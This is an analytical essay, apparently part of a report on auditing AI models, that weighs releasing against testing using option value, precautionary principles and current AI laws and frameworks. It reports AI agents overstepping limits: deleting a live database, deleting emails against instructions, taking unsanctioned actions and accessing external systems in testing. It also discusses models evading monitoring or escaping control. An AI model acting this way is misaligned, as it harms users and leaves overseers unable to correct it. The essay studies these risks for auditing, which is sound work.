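The economic argument goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and to work by the economist Henry in the same year. As Sunstein retells it, Arrow and Fisher imagined officials deciding whether to open a virgin redwood forest to logging. The officials can preserve the forest now and still log it later, but they can't bring it back once it is logged. If they don't yet know what the forest is worth and expect to find out, they should be willing to give up some timber income while they wait.

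The same reasoning applies to a model that may have a flaw. Suppose a model yields 10 units of benefit in each of two periods, but has a 10% chance of a flaw that does 60 units of harm per period. The flaw would become apparent after one period of either use or testing.

If the developer releases the model now, the expected result for the first period is 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 4 units. If withdrawing the model stops the harm, the second period yields 10 units with a probability of 90% and nothing otherwise, an average of 9. The expected total is 13 units. Testing first yields nothing in the first period and an average of 9 in the second, so releasing now is better.

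The harm might instead continue after withdrawal, for example if the model had leaked passwords that criminals kept using. The second period would then yield 9 − 0.1 × 60, or 3 units, and releasing now would yield 7 in total. Testing first would still yield 9, because the developer would discover the flaw before anyone was exposed to it. Since the harm would continue anyway, the developer might keep the flawed model in use, but releasing now would then still yield only 8.

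An auditor who compared only immediate release with a permanent ban would get this wrong, because that comparison leaves out the option of deciding later with better information. Release appears better in that comparison because two periods of use yield 2 × 4 = 8 units and a ban yields none.

The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. If the developer waited without testing and then released the model, the second period would yield 4 units. Testing raises this to 9, so the information is worth 5. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes this value of learning from the net value of waiting, which the business investment literature uses. Here the net value is 2, the difference between 9 and 7.

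The calculation includes no scale aversion, because it counts every unit of harm once. If the harm continued after withdrawal, testing would still be better whether the 60 units came from one break-in or from 60 small errors. A severity weight would be a poor substitute for the calculation. If the auditor doubled the harm in the case where withdrawal stops it, releasing now would score 10 − 0.1 × 120 + 9 = 7, and the auditor would hold back a model that should be released.

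When a harm is irreversible, testing becomes worthwhile at a lower probability of a flaw. If withdrawal stops the harm, the developer should test first when the chance of a flaw is above 1 in 6. If the harm continues after withdrawal, the threshold is 1 in 12.

### When waiting doesn't help

Testing first is better only if the test is informative and the delay does little damage. The table shows the effect of changing these assumptions one at a time.

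| Situation | Release now | Test first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal stops the harm | 13 | 9 | Release |
| The harm continues after withdrawal | 7 | 9 | Test |
| The harm continues, and the test finds half of all flaws | 7 | 6.5 | Release |
| The harm continues, and the test finds nothing | 7 | 4 | Release |
| The harm continues, and delay causes a lasting loss of 3 | 7 | 6 | Release |

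If a test detects an existing flaw with probability s, testing first yields 4 + 5s units, so the test must find at least 60% of flaws to be worth the delay. Over more than two periods, a weaker test could be enough, because the continuing harm would add up while the loss from the delay stayed the same. But ordinary test tasks would almost never reveal a failure as rare as Model B's, so repeating them would delay the release and give the auditor almost no information.

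Delay can also cause irreversible losses. If hospitals would use a model to detect infections earlier, some patients may die while the developer tests it. Sunstein makes a similar point about climate policy. Cutting fossil fuel use may prevent permanent damage to the climate, but it may also increase reliance on nuclear power, which carries irreversible risks too. Companies also can't recover the money they spend on new equipment. An auditor therefore has to look for irreversible losses from both releasing a model and delaying it.

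*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) also considers when to do safety research, modelling a developer that can insert a period of it earlier or later in the development of more capable AI. Earlier research protects more of the development that follows. But stronger models may make research more productive, and what researchers learn may apply less well to later models. In one case, half the knowledge still applies after each unit of growth in capability. Doing the research first is best if it is equally productive at every stage and all the knowledge carries over, but it need not be best otherwise. An auditor who asks for a year of testing should consider whether the results will still apply to the model in use after that year.

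A limited release may be better than a full release or a delay. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares three choices for a company considering AI: deploy it fully, wait, or pay for a pilot. With a pilot, the company learns how the technology works in its own organisation without committing to the full cost.

Suppose the developer in the example releases the model to a tenth of its users for the first period, and the harm continues after withdrawal. The first period yields a tenth of 4 units, or 0.4. The second yields 9 units minus 0.6 for continuing harm to the first users, for a total of 8.8 over both periods. That is slightly less than a perfect test would yield, but more than the 6.5 from a test that finds half of all flaws. The calculation assumes that a tenth of the users would reveal the flaw as reliably as all of them, which is unlikely for a failure as rare as Model B's.

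### Harms that build up with use

Some harms accumulate without any single decision that closes off a choice. For example, a coding model might add a few hidden security holes to customers' software every day. Each day of use increases the eventual damage, and researchers may later learn how easily attackers can exploit the holes. The economic case for the developer to restrict use until they know is less clear than it seems.

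Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied a society that consumes a possibly toxic good in two periods. The damage depends on total consumption and on the good's unknown toxicity. They asked whether a society that expects to learn more about the toxicity before the second period should consume less in the first than a society that faces the same risk but does not expect to learn more.

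The prospect of better information has two opposing effects. Better information will let the society use the good more efficiently later, so it can expect to be better off and has less reason to hold back now. But its later consumption will also depend on what it learns, which makes the future less certain and gives it a reason to be careful.

Which effect is larger depends on two measures of the society's preferences. Both are calculated from v, the utility of consumption, and its first, second and third derivatives, v′, v″ and v‴. Absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. Absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly people save when their future becomes less certain. Expecting better information justifies lower consumption now only if P is greater than 2A.

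For a standard utility function, v(c) = c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ), where γ is relative risk aversion, A is γ/c and P is (γ + 1)/c. The condition holds only if γ is below 1. Published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so they don't establish whether the condition holds. In a simulation, the prospect of more information cut early consumption from 10 to 4 when γ was 0.5, but increased it when γ was 2.

Gollier and colleagues then added irreversibility by assuming that society can't remove the accumulated substance faster than it decays. This creates an option value, which always favours caution, even for a society that is neutral towards risk. In the simulation with γ at 0.5, early consumption then fell from 10 to below 2. With γ at 2, the two effects opposed each other, so the overall result was ambiguous.

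An auditor who counts every unit of harm equally can therefore use the argument from lost options. The auditor would have to defend an assumption about people's attitude to risk to argue that the prospect of better information also calls for earlier restrictions on a harm that merely accumulates. The auditor can estimate the accumulated damage and include it in expected harm without that assumption.

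### The precautionary principle in Rio and in Britain

Governments wrote a similar concern into international agreements before economists had worked out when it was justified. Under the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992, governments that face a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage should not put off cost-effective precautions merely because the science is uncertain. This is a weak version of the precautionary principle, because governments may still reject a measure that costs too much.

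A group of scientists, lawyers and activists issued a strong version of the precautionary principle, the Wingspread Statement, in Wisconsin in 1998. It calls for precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. It doesn't mention costs or require the damage to be irreversible. The strictest versions of the principle would forbid an activity until scientists show that it will do no damage, which even a clean test record could not show.

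HSE quotes the Rio wording in *Reducing risks, protecting people*, but its own test is based on serious harm and uncertainty. It applies the precautionary principle when there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the chance is remote, and the evidence is too uncertain for an ordinary risk assessment. A good reason can be a sound theory or a resemblance to a known hazard. HSE includes irreversibility in a diagram of its procedures. As the likelihood of an event becomes more uncertain, assessors put more emphasis on its consequences, for example if these are serious or irreversible.

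HSE's assessors construct a credible scenario and plan for it. If they suspect that a chemical causes cancer, they may assume that it does and require strict controls. An auditor who can't estimate how often a model will leak passwords could similarly assume that it will leak one, and ask whether the customer could cancel the password before anyone used it. Assuming that the harm will happen is a sensible way to choose safeguards, but it doesn't belong in a calculation of expected harm, because it would give every credible catastrophe a probability of 1.

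HSE doesn't accept a lack of evidence of risk as proof of safety, although it allows that a thorough search that keeps finding nothing may be informative. It also notes that inspecting a critical component more often reduces uncertainty about whether it will fail, but makes failure less likely only if someone acts on the results. Similarly, testing an AI model for longer is useful only if someone acts on what the tests find.

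### Whether precaution forbids every option

Strong versions of the principle can rule out every available choice. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein called them "literally paralyzing" because every step, including doing nothing, creates some risk. Suppose an auditor is considering an agent that repairs security flaws in hospital software. A strong principle forbids releasing the agent, because it might damage a hospital's systems, and also forbids withholding it, because attackers might then exploit the flaws. The Rio version avoids this problem because it doesn't require eliminating every possible harm.

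The philosopher Peterson (2007) also raises a logical objection in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*. Even a minimal precautionary rule requires preferring the act that is less likely to have a fatal outcome, if the fatal outcomes are equally bad. This conflicts with the principle that some reduction in the chance of death could exactly make up for a worse mix of minor outcomes, such as more fevers and fewer headaches. Under the precautionary rule, the act with the lower chance of death is always strictly better, so the two acts can never be equally good.

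A defender can deny that there is an exact trade-off and always put avoiding death first, much as Rescher puts avoiding catastrophe before minimising expected deaths. But few people live by that rule, which would require accepting any number of broken legs to reduce the chance of one death by a billionth.

Peterson does accept precaution as a rule about what to believe. Wrongly believing that a substance is safe is more likely to cause a disaster than wrongly believing that it is dangerous, so a risk assessor should be more willing to raise a false alarm than to miss a real danger. Peterson illustrates this with a 2006 drug trial in London, in which six healthy volunteers became critically ill after receiving a new antibody at almost the same time. A ban on dangerous trials would have stopped most medical research. If the organisers had instead presumed that the drug might be dangerous, they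 could have checked that each volunteer remained healthy before giving it to the next.

An auditor who follows this advice should state where they applied the caution. If they count every ambiguous transcript as misconduct, plot the upper bound of the resulting rate and then use a high proportion factor, they have adjusted the verdict for the same doubt three times.

Other philosophers have tried to defend precaution as a rule for action by limiting its scope. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner adapts conditions that John Rawls set for maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. Decision-makers should use maximin only if they have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. Gardiner also requires the threats to be realistic, so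 that people cannot block an action by citing an invented disaster.

These conditions limit the rule to a few cases, so it usually doesn't cause paralysis. It wouldn't apply to the model in the two-period example, since the auditor knows the probability of a flaw and the users value the benefits. It might apply to a model that could permanently escape its developer's control and offers only small improvements over an existing product. Gardiner's conditions don't help the auditor much when withholding a model could also have unacceptable results, as with the agent that protects hospitals.

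In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Daniel Steel responds to the objection that the precautionary principle leads to paralysis. He requires precautions to be proportionate. A version of the principle must not forbid the precaution it is meant to justify, and decision-makers should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass this test. They can adjust how much evidence the principle requires and how severe the harm must be until it gives consistent advice.

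For the hospital agent, a rule against any conceivable harm forbids both release and delay. Suppose the auditor instead requires evidence of a specific way in which serious harm could occur. If tests have shown the agent deleting patient records, and nobody has evidence that attackers are exploiting the unrepaired flaws, the rule supports delay without also forbidding it. If there is evidence of attacks but none of deletions, the rule supports release. Steel's reply works, but much of the decision then depends on the standard of evidence, which the auditor should set before seeing the results.

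### Extinction and ruin

Some philosophers argue that losing everything is different in kind from losing almost everything. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Many people think the greater difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because the survivors of the first could rebuild a civilisation that might last for a very long time.

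Nick Bostrom quantified this idea in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If the Earth could support at least 10^16 future lives, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save at least 10^16 × 10^−8, or 100 million, lives on average. His definition of existential risk also includes disasters that people survive but that permanently destroy humanity's prospects.

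These arguments increase the estimated harm of extinction by including future generations, without requiring a separate severity weight. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) similarly defends special precautions against catastrophes partly because people fail to appreciate how large the expected losses are. An auditor can correct that mistake by calculating expected harm properly.

Philosophers who think an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody object that people who never exist lose nothing. On that view, killing everyone is worse than killing 99% of people mainly because more people die. David Thorstad makes a different objection in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). If the risk of extinction is high in every century, humanity probably won't last long even if it survives this one. In a simple model with a constant risk, eliminating all of this century's risk is worth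 only as much as one extra century of human life. The benefit is enormous only if the risk later falls to a very low level and stays there.

Another problem is that, on Bostrom's figures, a developer could justify almost any harm by claiming that its model cuts the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point. No audit could confirm or rule out a reduction that small.

In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Taleb and co-authors base their case on repeated exposure instead. They define ruin as a loss from which recovery is impossible, and argue that it becomes nearly certain if people take even a small risk of it often enough. Suppose each round of a bet has a 99% chance of increasing a gambler's wealth by 5% and a 1% chance of wiping it out. The average outcome grows by almost 4% a round, yet after 500 rounds the gambler has a 99.3% chance of having lost everything, so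 the average is a poor guide for someone who bets repeatedly.

Taleb and co-authors restrict their principle to harm that could spread through a whole system, because a local accident leaves the rest of the system able to recover. Model B's yearly break-in is local, however serious it is for the victim, and society has recovered from many larger losses, so the principle is no reason to weight Model B's 10,000 units more heavily. It would apply to a flaw that could disable every copy of a model on which hospitals, banks and power grids all relied.

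This approach is still open to Sunstein's objection, because refusing a technology can also carry a small risk of ruin. A ban on AI research, for example, might delay a defence against a pandemic. Restricting the approach to systemic harm makes such conflicts rarer but doesn't remove them. An auditor who takes extinction seriously should report it separately from the rest of the score, with the evidence for each step by which a model could contribute to it. Adding a guessed probability times 10^16 lives to the score would make everything the auditor had measured irrelevant.

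### Which AI misbehaviours can be undone

Irreversible harm has become a more practical concern as models have moved from answering questions to taking actions. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that a chatbot's mistake can often be corrected in the conversation, while an agent's mistake can change something outside the conversation. An early irreversible action also limits which corrections are possible later in the task.

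*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have a complete record of the earlier state, the person or agent responsible must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of deleted files is not enough if it lists only their names, and neither is a backup that nobody on the customer's staff can open.

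Destroyed data is often recoverable, but only if someone prepared for the loss. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an agent from the software company Replit that deleted a live database while nobody was supposed to change the code. In another case, the agent OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta. She had told it to wait for approval, and attributed the deletions to it losing that instruction when it summarised the conversation.

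*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among cases where recoverability was known, the harm was unrecoverable in 40%, took substantial effort to repair in 29% and was easy to repair in 31%. These figures show that users can't assume a backup exists. They aren't a reliable estimate of how often agents' mistakes are permanent, because people are probably more likely to report a permanent loss than one they fixed quickly. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, which allows further damage to build up.

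Restoring a backup can also cause harm. In experiments by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring a file to its state before the agent's edit also erased changes that a colleague had made since. Merging the versions preserved the later work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. An auditor who classes deletions as reversible should therefore check how quickly customers would notice them, since more later work may be at risk the longer a deletion goes unnoticed.

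A leak is harder to undo than a deletion because no backup can make someone forget what they have read. A customer can limit the damage from a leaked password by changing it soon enough, but has no such remedy for a leaked medical history. The invented model with five kinds of misbehaviour assigns 1,000 units of harm to a leak of confidential data and 200 to an unauthorised deletion, but the leak would be harder to undo even if those figures were reversed.

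Payments and official documents fall between these cases. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve kinds of action by reversibility and consequence. It rates drafting a memo as fully reversible, writing an internal case note as reversible, and moving funds or filing a report with a regulator as irreversible. A bank can sometimes recover a mistaken payment, but it usually needs the recipient's cooperation, so the payment fails the second of Waghmare and Sufi's requirements.

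Such labels are hard to assign consistently. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings on a five-level scale for 536 software tools that agents can use. When Sufi reviewed a sample with help from an AI system, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 were higher. Some of the disagreement concerned who could carry out the repair and whether outsiders might have seen the change. Waghmare and Sufi also warn that reversibility can't replace an assessment of severity, since a harm that someone eventually repairs may still be serious. An auditor should therefore record both reversibility and severity.

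Loss of human control is the most important case, because people need control to reverse many other harms. In the two-period example, releasing now yields 13 units only if the developer can withdraw a flawed model. A model that copied itself to outside computers, or disabled the system for shutting it down, would prevent withdrawal even if it had done no other damage. An auditor who counted only the damage so far would score such an act at zero. The auditor should instead treat it as the loss of an option and estimate how much harm the developer could no longer prevent.

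### When the right verdict is to test longer

Before asking for more testing, the auditor should check whether the developer can make the harm reversible. In the example, the model yields 13 units if withdrawal stops the harm and 9 if the developer tests first. Any measure that fully restores the ability to stop the harm is therefore better than testing if it reduces the 13 units by less than 4. For a model that deletes files, automatic backups might be enough. For a model that leaks data, the developer could restrict what the model can read or require human approval before it sends anything outside the company.

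If no such measure is available, the auditor should call for longer testing when the harm would last, a test has a good chance of revealing it, and the result could change the decision. The auditor should name the test and say which results would permit or prevent release. Testing Model B on another 50,000 ordinary tasks would be nearly useless, but a few hundred runs of a tempting hacking exercise might reveal within days whether it is inclined to break into outside systems. The auditor would still have to estimate how often real tasks resemble the exercise.

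The auditor should also set a date for the decision, since an open-ended delay prevents the developer from planning and may deprive its customers of benefits they can never recover. If the tests are still uninformative on that date, further delay has no option value, and the auditor has to either refuse release or allow it on the existing evidence. A limited release may then be reasonable if the developer can still withdraw the model and requires human approval for irreversible actions.

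## Fitting the verdict to current AI rules and audit practice

An auditor who refuses a release may find that the developer complies with every applicable law. By late 2026, California had a law on catastrophic risks from AI, the European Union had a code of practice, and New York had enacted a law that takes effect in January 2027. All three deal with rare and severe harm, but none sets a maximum frequency for it. An auditor can use their definitions of severe harm but has to find an acceptable level of risk elsewhere.

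### How American laws define a catastrophe

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that one of the most capable models will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident (archived copy in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user.

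HSE's criterion also starts at 50 deaths, but it adds a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year, which fixes a point on the F-N plot. California's definition has only a size, which is a vertical line on the plot. A model that would kill 60 people once a decade is on the same side of this line as one that would do so once in a million years. Either risk counts only if it is "foreseeable and material", and the law doesn't specify how likely a material risk has to be.

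The threshold could easily have been different, since an earlier version of the bill required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly. The definition in effect gives no weight to deaths below the final threshold. A model that caused one death in each of 1,000 separate incidents would fall outside it, even if those deaths were certain.

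The law doesn't define a single incident either. If a model with no human oversight stole $101 from each of 10 million bank accounts, the total would be $1.01 billion. That would exceed the threshold if the thefts counted as one incident, but each theft would fall far short if counted separately. An auditor would also find the threshold too high for most purposes. At £100 a unit, Model B's break-in does £1 million of damage, so neither Model A nor Model B would come close to the threshold.

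The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the amended version in March 2026. Both laws require developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to publish a framework with their own thresholds and safeguards, and then follow it, but neither forbids a company to release a model that poses a catastrophic risk. In New York, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later violation. This makes company thresholds enforceable, but it may also discourage precise ones, because it is clearer when a developer has broken a numerical limit than when it has broken a promise to use good judgement.

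Both laws also require developers to report some conduct that has harmed nobody. For example, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. The deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Legislators treated harmless conduct as evidence of future harm, and auditors should do the same with an attempted break-in that a firewall stops.

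### What the European code requires

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying duties began to apply to new models in August 2025, with enforcement due a year later.

Under Measure 4.1 of the code, a developer defines tiers for each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must be one that the current model has not reached. The developer may also consider how the model tends to behave and the size of the estimated risk. It must then justify why each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. This judgement must include a safety margin to allow for later gains in ability, tests that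 understate what the model can do, and safeguards that people or the model might get around. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer may not proceed.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but must set that level in advance. They therefore can't relax the standard when a release is due, though a developer that starts with a lenient standard can easily comply.

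The code also requires an estimate of the probability and severity of each harm. A developer may give ranges of percentages and euros, which an auditor could plot, or may write "unlikely" and "high", which satisfies the code but cannot be placed on an F-N plot. The code requires an overall judgement but gives no method for combining the separate risks into one. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers left this step implicit.

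Irreversibility appears in the code, but not in the test of acceptable risk. It is one of several features that help developers recognise a systemic risk, and it covers changes that would take extraordinary effort to repair as well as permanent ones. It also affects how quickly a developer must report an incident:

| What the model led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
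| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |

An auditor shouldn't read these deadlines as severity weights, since they would rank a data breach as worse than a death. The deadlines for a breach or a failing power grid may be shorter because authorities can still limit the damage if they hear about it early. The code's statement on the precautionary principle is similarly limited. Developers are expected to project current trends in adoption and research when they look for risks, which affects which risks they consider but not how much risk they may accept.

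### Thresholds that depend on ability

OpenAI (2026) presents its newest framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as an explanation of how the company meets the Californian and European requirements. The framework covers risks of severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

OpenAI's framework has three tiers for each of cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. A model reaches the second tier for loss of control if it does long, complex tasks about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its written reasoning. If Models A and B are equally capable, they belong in the same tier, even though one makes small errors and the other breaks into outside systems. OpenAI considers the scale and probability of harm when deciding whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards, but the framework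 sets no maximum probability.

OpenAI does build in some caution. It treats the ability a model shows in a single round of testing as a minimum, and it has assigned models to a higher tier when it couldn't rule out that they had reached it. This is close to Peterson's advice that a risk assessor should prefer a false alarm to a missed danger.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is still the company's main policy on the most serious risks. It has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and at Critical it also requires safeguards during development. *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, announced that Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways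 to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The threshold doesn't set a frequency for a severe attack.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examined the policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by then and found that all three relied on capability thresholds. The companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and seldom asked how likely that harm was. Anthropic's documents from 2026 do rate the risk of catastrophic misalignment, but in words such as "low", which an auditor can't convert into a frequency.

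### The case for explicit risk thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. In an example from Koessler and colleagues, the chance that criminals use a model to do a given amount of economic damage may not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. A regulator can also form a limit line by setting limits for several sizes of harm.

Koessler and colleagues argue that a risk threshold concerns the harm society cares about, while a capability may turn out to be harmless. A developer can also apply the same risk threshold to different dangers. If it sets separate capability thresholds for hacking and persuasion, it may accept far more risk from one than from the other without noticing. And if it has to name an acceptable level of risk in advance, it can't wait to see an estimate and then decide that level is acceptable.

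The main difficulty is that estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to choose capability thresholds, which are easier to test. The developer first sets the acceptable risk, then maps the steps that lead from the model to the harm, and works out how capable a model can be before the risk exceeds that level.

The same method works for a model's tendencies. Suppose a regulator allows one break-in of 10,000 units every ten years, and a model like Model B does 10 million tasks a year. An auditor would need about 300 million clean runs of ordinary tasks to show that the model complies. But suppose the auditor knows that only 1 task in 20,000 offers a real temptation to break in, which is 500 tasks a year, and that a monitor stops 90% of attempts. The model can then attempt a break-in in at most 2 of every 1,000 tempting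 tasks and still comply, because 500 × 0.002 × 0.1 is 0.1 break-ins a year. About 1,500 clean runs of a tempting exercise would show that it stays within this limit, provided the assumptions about temptation and the monitor are correct.

A risk threshold also gives developers a reason to produce low estimates. After 10,000 runs without a break-in, a developer can estimate the frequency of break-ins at zero, 500 or 3,000 a year, depending on its convention for estimating the rate of events that never occurred. If the limit is one break-in every ten years, only the estimate of zero passes, and the developer will be tempted to choose it. A regulator that sets the limit should therefore also prescribe the convention.

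Ziosi and colleagues describe further obstacles. Most AI risk-management standards predate general-purpose models and assume a system with a narrow use. Methods for anticipating misuse are immature, and most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. If a developer overlooks some of the ways its model could cause harm, the summed frequency of harm will be too low, and the model may pass a threshold it should fail.

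Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them, at least until estimates improve. They also think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the thresholds, because doing so involves weighing harms against benefits and the costs of safety. This is sensible advice, but a developer can ignore a threshold that only informs its decisions. A duty to publish reasons for exceeding the threshold, like the one the Dutch imposed for their guide value, would make it harder to ignore.

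### Comparing a model with what already exists

Some rules measure marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what people already face. The argument for this is strong where equivalent tools are freely available, because withholding one more would prevent little harm. For example, the European code exempts a developer from its security requirements if the model is less capable than one that anybody can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

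The weakness of this approach is that the baseline can move. Suppose an auditor approves any model that is at most 20% riskier than the one before it. After ten versions, the risk could be more than six times as high (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2), even though every version passed. Several developers together can have a similar effect. If ten of them each raise the yearly chance of a major cyberattack by half a percentage point, each may meet a limit on marginal risk while the total chance rises by five points.

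The rules differ in how well they prevent this. OpenAI's second tier for biological and chemical weapons compares a model's help for novices with the tools available in 2021, so newer models can't raise the baseline. California's law excludes the risk from information that people can get in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the general kind of AI model the law covers. A developer therefore can't excuse its model because a rival's model gives the same dangerous advice.

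The European code is more permissive. A developer has lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must normally have been through the full risk assessment, but one released before the code was published can also qualify if it meets the other conditions. In that case, the reference model's risk may never have been judged acceptable under the code.

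The natural baseline for a model's own misconduct is whatever its customers would otherwise use. If they would otherwise use a model that breaks into outside systems twice a year, releasing Model B, which does so once a year, would halve the number of break-ins. That is a good reason for a customer to switch, but it doesn't show that one break-in a year is tolerable. The company that Model B breaks into may have preferred that customers use neither model.

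### How published audits combine their findings

Developers and outside testers usually publish separate rates and then add a judgement in words. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, gave a rate for getting around safeguards and a rating of "low" for catastrophic alignment risk, with no formula linking the two. OpenAI's researchers simulated the use of new models and forecast separate rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

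A tester could instead pool the results into a single figure for each model, such as the share of runs in which it cheated across 25 scenarios. These figures are easy to compare, but they can hide how the cheating is spread across scenarios. If every scenario has the same number of runs, a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%, the same as a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. The first model may have a specific flaw that its developer can fix, while the second is harder to predict. The share of runs also counts trivial and dangerous shortcuts equally.

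Pooling results from different tasks can obscure a severe finding. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. If an auditor combined these runs with 10,000 harmless ones from ordinary tasks, the rate would be 0.09%. Both figures are correct, but a company that planned to use the model for hacking exercises would see the risk only from the first.

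The European code partly guards against this. Developers must give regulators at least five random samples from each relevant test. If a model misbehaves in 1 run in 1,000, five random samples have about a 0.5% chance of including such a run. But the developer must also hand over any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk, so it can't rely on random sampling to conceal a severe case.

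Developers tend to act directly on severe incidents. In August 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), tightened the isolation of its research systems and began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes keeping models in isolated environments during research.

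OpenAI's pause doesn't show that it gives severe harm extra weight, because a developer that counted all harm equally could also have good reason to stop until it had repaired the test environment. If one model escapes, every other model tested there may be able to do the same, so one escape raises the estimated frequency of escapes across the company's research. Similarly, under the European code, a serious incident or near miss can oblige a developer to revisit its argument that the risk is acceptable.

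OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any further frontier training by reinforcement learning, and describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". A safety case doesn't average results across runs, so if it depends on the claim that a test environment is sealed, one escape refutes it, no matter how many runs had none.

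### Guidance for a model and a rule for its auditor

Developers also write guidance for the models themselves, such as the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude. A developer could use such guidance to tell a model to accept a slightly worse average outcome in return for less variation. That instruction would have a different purpose from a severity weight, though an auditor might take it as support for one.

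Suppose an agent can delete a customer's old files immediately, which saves 2 units of effort but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying data worth 1,000 units. The average gain is 1 unit. If the agent asks first, it gains 0.5 units for certain. An agent instructed to be cautious would ask, giving up 0.5 units on average. This can be wise because the agent may have misjudged the 1 in 1,000 chance, and thousands of identical copies may be making the same mistake.

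The auditor judges the results of those choices. A model that follows the instruction will delete important data less often, which already improves its F-N curve and lowers its expected harm, so the auditor doesn't need a severity weight to give it credit. If the model ignores the instruction, the auditor can report that as misconduct and raise the estimated frequency of severe harm. An agent usually has to act on what it knows at the time, whereas an auditor can run more tests, ask for the logs or postpone the verdict.

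### One weighted score

To reach an overall verdict on Models A and B, an auditor could calculate a single score for each, with or without extra weight for severe events. Suppose the auditor runs each model on 10,000 realistic tasks. Model A gives about 10 false answers, and Model B has a 99.9% chance of doing nothing wrong in the whole run. If the auditor counts only the failures seen in the test, Model A scores 10,000 units a year and Model B scores zero.

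Adding an allowance for unseen break-ins still leaves Model A with a slightly worse score. Neither model broke in, so the 95% upper bound is 3,000 break-ins a year for both, and the allowance adds 30 million units to each score. A severity weight can't reverse the order, because it multiplies the same allowance for both models. To give Model B the worse score, the auditor needs other evidence, such as an exercise that tempts the models to break in or a record of real incidents.

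A developer can game the score by improving whatever the auditor can measure. If it halves Model A's error rate, 50,000 test runs will show about 25 errors instead of 50, and its score will improve. Halving Model B's rate of break-ins prevents the same amount of harm, 5,000 units a year, but the same number of runs will almost certainly show no break-ins before or after the change. A developer that wants a better score will therefore pay for the improvement to Model A.

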